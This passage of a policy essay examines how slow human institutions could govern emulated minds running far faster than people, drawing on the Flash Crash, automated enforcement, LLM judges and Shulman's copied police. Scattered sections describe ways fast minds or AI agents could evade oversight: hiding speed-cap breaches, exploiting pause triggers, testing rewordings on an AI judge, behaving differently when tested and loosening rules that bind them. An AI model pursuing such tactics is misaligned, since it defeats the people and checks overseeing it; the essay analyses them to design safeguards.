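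John's hidden copies save him money, but breaking a speed cap would mainly save time, because an hour of thought costs the same at any speed if Hanson's cost assumption holds. A capped firm loses little when many copies can share the work, so it has little reason to cheat. The temptation to cheat is greatest when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or the design of a weapon.

Suppose ten equally able firms compete for a patent worth $10 million, and the work takes ten subjective years and can't be split up to run in parallel. Under a cap of ten times human speed, each firm needs one clock year and has a 10% chance of winning. A firm that secretly runs at 1,000 times human speed finishes in less than four days and is almost certain to win, which raises its expected gain by about $9 million. If the chance of detection is 1%, the fine would have to exceed $900 million to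 deter this. The firm could also avoid suspicion by waiting most of the year and filing a week before its rivals. Laboratory tests and other physical work would shrink its lead, but if the work were pure thought, inspectors would again have to examine every capable computer.

A tax on speed might tempt fewer people to cheat than a cap would, because an evader would save only the tax and would not gain a head start that nobody else could buy. The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the exchange, imagined a society of "slower-paced, more generous-minded" emulations and thought a tax on rapid copying might bring it about. Hanson had also preferred taxing copies to forbidding them. But under a tax on speed, the richest minds would pay and stay fast, and those are probably the minds that courts most need to keep up with.

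### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are the best real example of slow institutions governing fast actors. Trading programs react within milliseconds, while the people who write and enforce the rules take months or years.

On 6 May 2010, with US markets already volatile, a mutual fund company began an unusually large sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. Its software aimed to make its sales 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as the market became busier.

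High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, bought some of the contracts at first. Then they began trading them among themselves, some 27,000 in about 15 seconds. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it was set to do when a cascade of orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then held a short auction to find a new opening price. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the mutual fund company's software kept selling into the rising market until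 2:51.

The halt did not cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The table shows how long each response took, counting from the start of the large sale. The last column gives the equivalent time for a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human.

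| Event | Clock time since the sale began | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second halt begins | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| Most prices have recovered | 36 minutes | 25 days |
| Regulators publish preliminary findings | 12 days | 33 years |
| Regulators approve a new rule on trading halts | 5 weeks | 96 years |
| Regulators publish their final report | 147 days | 400 years |
| British police arrest Navinder Sarao | 5 years | 5,000 years |
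| A US judge sentences Sarao | 9.7 years | 9,700 years |

The publication dates come from the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) by the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. Record-keeping caused part of the delay. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explained that trading ran in microseconds but that the data needed to reconstruct it were neither standardised nor fully automated.

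Sarao was a trader in London. The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) accused him of manipulating the E-mini market, partly by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The regulator filed its complaint in secret on 17 April 2015 and made it public when police arrested him days later. How much he contributed to the crash remains uncertain.

He faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 the judge gave him one year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats.

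BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes the investigators as fairly naive about electronic markets when they arrested Sarao. He taught them to recognise manipulation in order records, they reprogrammed their detection software, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people. Human regulators can therefore learn from a fast-moving offence years afterwards, provided that offenders still use similar tricks. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would have had five thousand subjective years to invent new tricks before the arrest.

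### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and by how much each usually held. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. On the earlier days, these accounts made about a third of trades by volume.

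The relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly while the market fell, but the slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. The faster traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the halt they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further.

An automatic pause triggered by fast traders departing from their usual pattern might therefore have failed to trigger during the crash. The exchange's software monitored prices instead, and it worked. Regulators of emulations would probably also do better to base pauses on measurable effects, such as money moved or copies started, because a group of fast minds could do great damage even if each behaved as usual.

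The study also found that high-frequency traders regularly traded just before prices changed. On ordinary days they initiated 34% of all purchases at the best price on offer, but 58% of the last hundred contracts bought before that price rose. This fits a theory called stale-quote sniping, in which a fast trader sees new information and accepts an old offer before its slower owner can withdraw it. Fast emulations could do the same to any human who leaves an offer open.

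### Halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

In June 2010, US regulators extended automatic halts to individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Price bands, which replaced this rule from 2013, forbid trades too far from a share's recent average price, commonly more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading halts for five minutes. The bands prevent trades outside the permitted range, whereas the earlier rule took effect only after the price had moved.

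The evidence on whether halts calm markets is mixed. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) used Nasdaq order records to compare trading with and without the new halts. The rule changed how traders behaved even before a halt took place. Halts tended to break a run of falling or rising prices and helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices became more volatile and trading more expensive.

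Trading halts can also speed up selling, because people who expect a halt try to sell before it. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early that day, and on 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. US markets had nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015. Many were in funds whose value depended on shares that were also halted, which made the funds harder to price.

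Fast minds would be better able to anticipate a pause. With one second's warning, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly 17 subjective minutes to move its money or start copies elsewhere. Regulators could keep secret the exact condition that triggers a pause, but then honest minds could not know how to avoid it.

A pause must also stop the emulations themselves to give humans time to catch up. In 2010, the exchange halted trades for five seconds but let traders go on thinking. A human would barely have noticed that halt, but an emulation at a speedup of 1,000 would have had the equivalent of 83 minutes to think. Even for the markets of 2010, an official advisory committee thought that five seconds had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

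Some exchanges instead delay every order slightly. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This "speed bump" gives the exchange time to update certain resting orders before a fast trader can take advantage of them, which protects slow traders without requiring them to react faster. An emulation at a speedup of 1,000 would experience the delay as about a third of a second.

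Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. Exchanges usually handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, so being a millionth of a second ahead can be worth a great deal. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then settle them all together at a single price. Traders who submitted orders within the same interval would compete on price instead of speed. If one trader reacts sooner than another by a time *d* and the interval lasts *b*, being faster helps only when news arrives during the last *d* of the interval, which happens with probability

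*d* / *b*.

A lead of a ten-thousandth of a second would therefore matter for only one piece of news in a thousand.

The interval between auctions would have to be much longer if humans were competing with emulations. Suppose a human needs ten seconds to react and an emulation needs almost none. With one auction an hour, the emulation's lead would matter only for news that arrives in the last ten seconds before an auction, or about 0.3% of news. Other institutions could copy the idea. For example, a patent office could treat all applications from the same month as simultaneous and divide the rights among the applicants, which would reduce the reward for secretly breaking a speed cap.

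Batching equalises reaction times but not how much thinking each bidder can do. An emulation at a speedup of 1,000 could spend six subjective weeks planning its bid for each hourly auction. This hardly matters if the right bid is obvious once the news is out, but the human will usually lose if finding it requires long analysis.

### Many ways around a barrier

Markets are an unusually favourable case because an exchange controls all access to trading. Nobody can trade an E-mini without going through the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose software can refuse an order, delay it or halt all trading. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, since a trade is an entry in their own records.

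Even in 2010 this control had a gap, because the Chicago exchange could halt the E-mini but not the shares in the underlying index, which traded on many other exchanges. The worst prices of the day were on those exchanges, which is why the June rule covered all US exchanges at once.

An emulation can write to a person, hire a contractor, break into a computer or move to another data centre, and no single organisation can block all of these. Waiting periods and pauses should work reasonably well for channels that have a gatekeeper. Banks can hold payments, land registries can delay transfers, and a data-centre owner can stop every mind on its machines. Conversation has no gatekeeper, and nobody can undo what a person has already learned or come to believe.

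### Lost output, rival states and detention

The harm a speed cap does depends on how far people can divide the work. A company that splits a task among a hundred slower copies may lose only some time coordinating them. But a problem that one mind has to work on for 50 subjective years would take 18 days at a speedup of 1,000 and five years under a cap of ten. If the answer were a treatment for a deadly disease, more people would die before it was found. The cap might also favour those already in good positions. In his 1994 essay on emulations, Hanson argued that delaying the technology would increase inequality, because computers would be cheaper and faster by the time it arrived, giving its first users a larger advantage.

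States would have an even stronger reason than companies to cheat. In a one-month diplomatic crisis, planners running at ten times human speed would have ten subjective months to prepare, and planners at 1,000 times would have 83 years. A government that suspected its rival of breaking the cap would be tempted to break it too. Inspectors can recognise a uranium enrichment plant by what it contains, but a data centre running emulations above the cap may look just like one running lawful software. A treaty would therefore need inspections more intrusive than most governments now allow.

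Hughes thought a global authority would have to be legitimate and accountable, and pointed out that the US presidency was not such an authority. A global authority would probably also be slow. If its members took a year to agree on an inspection, a hidden mind at a speedup of 1,000 would have a thousand subjective years to finish its work and move.

Pausing an emulation also resembles locking up a person, though the comparison is imperfect. A paused mind feels nothing and does not age, so it loses none of its subjective life if it restarts later. But it falls behind those who keep running. In the US, a judge must usually review an arrest made without a warrant within 48 hours. After a pause that long, friends running at a speedup of 1,000 would be five and a half years older, and the emulation's skills might be out of date and its job gone. The pause would do much less harm if everyone it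 knew had stopped too.

Unlike a prisoner, a paused mind cannot call a lawyer or argue for release, and if nobody ever restarts it, the pause amounts to death. The law should therefore probably treat a long pause of one individual as detention, even though it causes no suffering, and require a hearing and a fixed end date. Brief pauses that apply to everyone are more like a trading halt or a red traffic light.

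Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens if a pause expires before an official has reached a decision. The Chicago exchange reopened automatically after five seconds. If emulations restarted the same way, a dangerous one could simply wait out the pause, which it would not experience. If they stayed off until an official released them, a backlog could keep innocent minds switched off for months. Slowing a suspect to human speed would avoid the worst of both outcomes, because the suspect could speak to a lawyer and attend its own hearing while investigators worked. The suspect would still fall behind its faster friends, and its operator would have to make sure that no other copy was running elsewhere.

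## Enforcement by software

An automatic pause stops a mind without deciding whether it has done anything wrong. Software could also make that decision and impose the penalty within a few subjective minutes of the act. In the debate between Hanson and Hughes, Hughes used his own commute in Connecticut to show what such enforcement would change. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years. Enforcing the limit with police would take about ten times as many officers, which nobody could afford. With a smart highway, or a GPS tracker in each car, detection would be easy and fines automatic. Voters might then raise the limit to the 80 miles an hour that people usually drove, or keep the old limit and collect the fines, and Hughes called either outcome "a democratic choice."

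Voters would also have to reconsider the size of the fines. Ten years of commuting comes to about 5,000 trips, so Hughes got a ticket for roughly one speeding trip in 2,500. If a ticket costs $200, speeding cost him an average of 8 cents a trip. If every speeding trip brought a ticket, the average penalty would be 2,500 times as high, and legislators who wanted to keep it unchanged would have to cut the fine to 8 cents.

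People may also reject strict enforcement once they experience it. Browne, Gazze and colleagues ran an experiment in Fresno, California, where water meters could show which households broke the limits on outdoor watering. Automatic fines raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut summer water use by 3%. They also raised complaints by 1,102%, and the city dropped the scheme. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a note on this experiment, Van Doren suggests that strict laws with little enforcement may be "optimal hypocrisy", since passing them satisfies activists.

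A backlash like Fresno's protects people only if they have political influence. If all copies of a person shared one vote, humans could choose very strict enforcement for emulations without facing it themselves.

### From statute to sanction

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides automated enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A programmer must first write the law as code, and the accused may appeal at the end. For a red-light camera, the code might define an offence as entering the junction more than 0.2 seconds after the light turns red. The camera records the time and photographs the car. A program checks the record against the code and looks up the owner from the number plate. It then prints a ticket, which the owner can contest before a human official.

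Software can also block an act before it happens. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) contrasts courts and police, which act after a breach, with rules built into code, which make a breach very difficult. This is a great advantage against a fast mind, because a penalty a thousand subjective years away might not deter even a patient one. A bank's program that blocks a false payment works equally well whether or not the mind is patient.

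The program needs records frequent enough to follow the emulation's activity. At a speedup of 1,000, a log updated once per clock second would leave nearly 17 subjective minutes between entries. The program must also make very few mistakes. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper at that speedup makes 1,000 payments each subjective day, or a million each clock day, and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A program that catches every fraud but wrongly stops 0.1% of honest payments would stop 100 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones each clock day. If a human took ten minutes to review each wrongly stopped payment, this one bookkeeper would require 21 full-time reviewers.

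Hartzog and colleagues argue that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement and some inefficiency at another, for instance by having people hear appeals. Legislators wrote most laws assuming that enforcement would be costly and therefore selective. For fast minds, however, the human stage would limit the speed of the whole system. One compromise is to let software take only steps that a person can undo, such as holding a payment in a separate account. Even this can do lasting harm, because freezing a fast mind's account for one clock week would leave it without money for 19 subjective years.

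Automatic enforcement seems to change behaviour. At 29 speed cameras in Washington, D.C., the share of passing vehicles that received a citation fell from 1.18% in the first month to 0.79% after a year, according to *Data Enforced* (2021). Some drivers may have slowed down everywhere, while others may only have learned where the cameras were. A fast-running emulation would have far more subjective time to learn where its own behaviour was monitored.

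### Rules, standards and the programmer's choices

A rule specifies in advance what is forbidden, such as driving above 55 miles an hour, while a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves a court to decide afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes moving legal systems to machine speed, cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules are easy to translate into code. Provisions that call for judgement still need a human decision-maker.

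The difficulty is mostly in the facts. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

A programmer could write this test in one line, but applying it to a bookkeeper who paid an invoice without checking it requires an estimate of how likely the invoice was to be false, given everything the bookkeeper knew about that supplier. No sensor records this probability, and two sensible people might estimate it quite differently. Speed complicates *B* too, since an hour's checking takes a mind at a speedup of 1,000 only 3.6 seconds of clock time.

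Legislators can replace a standard with detailed rules, and the law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that this pays when the same situation comes up often. If writing the rules costs *R*, applying them costs *a* per case and applying the standard costs *b* per case, rules are cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

*R* / (*b* − *a*).

If drafting the rules costs $1 million and reduces the cost per case from $1,010 to $10, the break-even point is 1,000 cases. A society of fast minds would reach that number in less calendar time, but it might also abandon the regulated practice before human drafters had finished the rules.

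Even rules that seem precise contain gaps that appear only when someone tries to code them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a study in which legally trained people coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act and produced different versions unless they first agreed on key terms. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in 2022 and got different parliaments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Ben Green and colleagues found that the divide between computer science and law makes translating law into code "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

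Sometimes the code departs from the rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026) found an example in the system that American baseball uses to judge pitches. Under the rulebook, a pitch is a strike if it passes through any part of a three-dimensional zone above home plate. The system instead checks whether the ball crosses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, so a curving ball can clip the official zone and still miss the rectangle.

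Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much programmers decide when they code even a law as simple as a speed limit. They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and gave the data, with the speed limits along the route, to 52 programmers who worked separately. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks. One group had to code the letter of the law. Another had to code its intent, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

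Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where at most two police cars waited on any given day. The specification reduced the disagreement but did not end it. Each programmer had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether to allow a margin. The margin mattered because hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit.

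A law for emulations would raise the same kind of problem. Suppose it forbids starting a copy without a licence. When an operator moves a mind from one machine to another, two copies may exist for a few milliseconds. Restoring a mind after a crash also starts a copy. A strict program might find an honest data centre operator guilty thousands of times a day. A program that ignored copies lasting under a second would let a fast mind do many subjective minutes of unlicensed work at a time.

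Code also leaves out excuses that nobody foresaw. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital can argue necessity before a judge. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers making the algorithm itself the law and points out that an accused person could then appeal only by challenging the law itself. It adds that only people who can read code could know what the law was.

MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that impartial law ideally requires as much automation as possible, because human enforcers are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can work at leisure and let others check for bias, which an officer cannot do during an arrest. But he concedes that automation suits a "rote" conception of law, in which officials apply clear rules literally. On a "deliberation" conception, law is a continuing argument about what the rules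 mean and when they apply, and only parts of it, such as parking and income tax, seem ready for automation. Deciding how the law should classify a new practice among fast minds would require a great deal of deliberation.

### Robodebt and the DAO

Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated debts even though the rule it enforced was precise. From July 2016, the government used software to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the program took annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then nothing while on benefits, the program would record an income of A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and the government would demand money back. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.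 The software started about 20,000 cases a week, about as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. His ruling settled only the case before him. The government did not appeal, and it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed in 2020 to repay the money. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

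People could appeal against Robodebt and win, but each successful appeal cancelled only one debt while the program kept issuing others. A court that supervises automatic enforcement therefore needs the power to suspend the whole program quickly. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have lived under Robodebt for more than 3,300 subjective years.

The DAO failed in the opposite way, because its software let a thief take money that the investors had not meant to release. It was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger, and in spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Investors voted on how to spend the money, and the program carried out their decisions without managers or a bank.

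When investors withdrew money, the program mistakenly sent the ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a second program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the DAO had updated the balance. By repeating this, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

Ethereum's users argued for weeks about what to do. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* explains that if code is the law, a program's unexpected behaviour is a feature and not an error, so on that view the attacker had stolen nothing. Most users disagreed. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, they adopted a new version of the ledger that moved the ether to where investors could recover it. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

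The reversal succeeded partly because the fund's code prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave humans time to act. In that time, a mind at a speedup of 1,000 would have had 90 subjective years to prepare for the vote or find another flaw. Human decisions still mattered in a system designed to do without them, which fits the observation in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* that such systems move trust to the programmers, companies and others who run them.

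### Language models as judges

Language models might ease the problem with standards, because they can apply "reasonable care" to facts described in ordinary words without anyone first converting the standard into code. If a model could read a case file and write a decision in ten minutes, a litigant at a speedup of 1,000 would wait about a subjective week instead of centuries.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Prompts intended to make the model decide more like the judges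 failed.

A second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law should govern damages from a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Both models are now old, so these results probably understate what current models can do on such tasks.

This does not necessarily make the models better judges. According to a comment in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the first result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judgement instead of replicating it. Posner has since argued that models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago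 Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. For governing fast minds, strict adherence to precedent would be useful in familiar cases but risky in new ones, where the precedents come from a slower society.

Jonathan Choi reached a less favourable result in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He found that models' legal interpretations depended heavily on how he phrased the question and which model he used. A fast emulation could exploit this by privately testing drafts of its argument on the model that will judge them. If 1% of rewordings turned a losing argument into a winning one, 300 independent attempts would give the emulation a 95% chance of finding one that works. At one attempt per subjective hour and a speedup of 1,000, this would take 18 clock minutes. Keeping the model secret, using a panel of several models, or having a human check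 surprising results would make the search harder.

Institutions that use these systems have mostly kept a human in charge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar arrangement for courts, which it calls "simulated judgments". The model helps write the opinion, while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Fast litigants might accept waiting an hour of clock time for the judge to read a draft, but an hour is far too long to wait for approval of each payment.

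### Agents that refuse, and agents that make law

Some lawyers would rather build obedience to the law into AI than punish AI for breaking it. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that governments should require AI agents to be built this way for high-stakes work, especially government work. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its user as readily as it does anything else. They worry that a ruler with enough AI henchmen would no longer need human soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders.

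The law could also impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights. These duties would give an agent rules to obey, even if no court could usefully fine or imprison it.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) shares the aim but doubts that present methods will work on agents much more capable than people. An agent might avoid obvious violations and commit others that humans cannot detect. Models already often detect tests and behave differently during them. Obeying existing law might also not be enough, because legislators wrote it for humans. Billions of rapid decisions could each be lawful and together do great harm. Kolt acknowledges the objection that law has long dealt with corporations and governments, which also have superhuman capabilities, but he calls its record mixed.

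He argues more broadly that AI agents will have several roles in the legal system at once. They will be subjects of law in practice, since their actions either comply with it or break it. They will use law when they sign contracts or seek help from courts, and they will also make and enforce it. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI in national lawmaking. An agent with influence over the rules that bind it could loosen them for its own benefit, and it could produce new rules faster than people could learn them.

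Kolt has a related worry about perfect enforcement. If software punishes every small breach, people who want to challenge an unjust law may be punished before a court hears them. Whoever controls the software also gains enormous power. Because most agents will probably run on a handful of models, a mistake in one model could appear in many courts and agencies at once. A fast mind that learned to exploit the mistake could then do so in all of them.

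Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein favour giving AI systems some private rights, such as the right to make contracts, because trade would give them a reason to stay peaceful. Kolt warns that this could backfire, because corporations with legal rights have sometimes reshaped the law in their own favour. Other scholars he cites are more hopeful that ordinary sanctions can influence machines.

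### Limits around an emulated mind

*Law-Following AI* relies on designers who can shape an agent's behaviour. An emulation would instead inherit its motives from the person scanned, and Hanson assumes engineers could barely change them. This has an advantage, because many people already accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, and their emulations would presumably start with the same attitude. Kolt hopes for agents with this attitude, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. But an employer who wanted a henchman could scan somebody who lacked it.

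If engineers learned to install obedience, they would be altering a person. Hughes wanted laws against drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a device that made an emulation unable to break the law would be much like those. It would also prevent the emulation from disobeying an unjust law. MacIntosh thinks that part of understanding law is knowing that one should sometimes break it.

The main constraints would therefore have to be built into the computers and services that emulations use. A data centre's software could block a copy from starting without a licence, and a bank's could block a payment that matched no invoice. Law-following AI agents could run some of these services and apply standards as well as rules. Unlike emulations, these agents would have designers who could test and change them, so the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues may suit the agents better than the emulations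 they control.

Such controls would catch the emulated bookkeeper's forged invoice more reliably than the threat of a distant prosecution would deter it. They would be less effective against an optimistic estimate of how much a struggling customer will eventually pay. That estimate is fraudulent only if the bookkeeper does not believe it, and the bank's software cannot detect beliefs. A human or emulated judge could not observe them directly either, but could question the bookkeeper and consider what an honest colleague would have written.

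Each service also records only part of what a mind does. An emulation might borrow money from one bank, bet against a company's shares through another and publish a false rumour about the company on a third service. The loan and the trade look lawful on their own, and the publisher may not know that the rumour is false or that its author will profit. Combining the records would expose more fraud, but one program would then monitor nearly everything each emulation did, and its operator would hold the kind of power that Kolt fears.

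Engineers would maintain these services at human speed unless software or fast minds did that work too. If engineers took one clock day to repair a flaw in a bank's payment checks, an emulation at a speedup of 1,000 could exploit it for 2.7 subjective years. A cap on the total that any account can send in a clock hour would limit the loss even if nobody had identified the flaw. The cap is a simple rule that works regardless of anyone's motives, and the bank can apply it to every mind at any speed. However, it would also delay honest emulations with large bills to pay.

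## Police and judges who are themselves emulations

A human judge who wanted to question the bookkeeper about an optimistic estimate would take months to reach the case. An emulated judge running at the bookkeeper's speed could ask almost immediately. At a speedup of 1,000, forty hours of hearings would take 2.4 minutes of clock time. Emulated police officers, inspectors and auditors could do the other enforcement work that needs a person, also at the speed of the minds they watch.

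### A police force from one saved state

A government would need a great many of these enforcers and some reason to trust them. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how it might get both from a single mind. An operator would store a snapshot of an emulation, called a saved state, and start identical copies from it.

The government would first choose a candidate with ability, suitable values and an unusual attitude to survival, since most copies would exist for only a few hours. Shulman thinks enough people have this attitude. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard the end of a copy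 as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

Next, testers start many copies and put them in staged situations, such as an offer of a bribe or an order to arrest an innocent person. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) imagine going much further. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same person, some of them under stress or drugged, while software checked their brain activity for signs of lying. They could also watch how copies turned out after years in different surroundings. At a speedup of 1,000, a subjective year takes just under nine hours. If 10,000 copies each faced a different bribe and none accepted, the failure rate for offers of that kind would very probably be below 0.03%.

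A copy might behave well only because it suspected a test. Hanson thinks this suspicion would be useful. He expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so an officer who met a strange temptation on duty would suspect another test and be especially reliable. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that testers at least as capable as the officer could find and remove any clue that gave a test away. But some situations would take too many resources to fake, including any that unfold over a long time.

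The last part of Shulman's method avoids much of that problem. The government stores the state that passed the tests, runs as many copies as it needs, and replaces each one after a short shift with a new copy of the same state. No officer runs long enough to be worn down by years of bad company. At a speedup of 1,000, an eight-hour shift lasts 29 seconds, so 3,000 officers would pass through a single post in one clock day. Each would start rested, with the loyalties that the testers had examined.

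Each copy would also arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. If an officer on a long fraud case needed an hour of each eight-hour shift to read the last officer's notes, the service would lose an eighth of its working time. Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned the file, and starting later shifts from that snapshot. But the new snapshot would include experience that the original testers never saw, so they would have to test it again.

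### One officer for every other resident

Shulman says that a government could copy an emulated officer's saved state billions of times, and that there might be one such officer for every other resident. For comparison, in 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180.

A force of that size could stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction or copying emulations illegally. Shulman says it could either uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method works equally well for both, because it preserves whatever loyalties the candidate had. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that advanced AI could likewise free dictators from relying on other people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman also discussed how hard it would be to prevent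 coups once AI is key to the military and police.

If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a force with *k* officers per resident needs

*k* × (officers' speed / residents' speed)

times as much computing power as the residents use. One officer per 100 residents, all at the same speed, therefore adds about 1%. With officers always on duty, each resident would get about 14 minutes of an officer's attention in every subjective day, which is a lot by the standards of present policing. Shulman's one officer for every two residents would add 50%, so a third of all computing power would go to the police.

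Watching biological humans this closely would be harder to afford. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, hardware that could probably match a human brain's computing rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If computing prices kept falling at past rates, that would drop to between about $300 and $15,000 a year after a decade. But the $10 estimate is for newly designed AI, and the earlier estimate for a brain emulation, $40,000 an hour, is 4,000 times higher.

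Hanson doubts that shared loyalty would be as useful as Shulman thinks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that teams and firms share values fairly well but nations much less so, which suggests that keeping values aligned in large groups takes a lot of effort. A group that uses only brief copies of one central mind would also innovate less. Copies that adapted to different tasks could not easily merge what they had learned, and the best all-round copy might do each job much worse than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same coordination with less effort.

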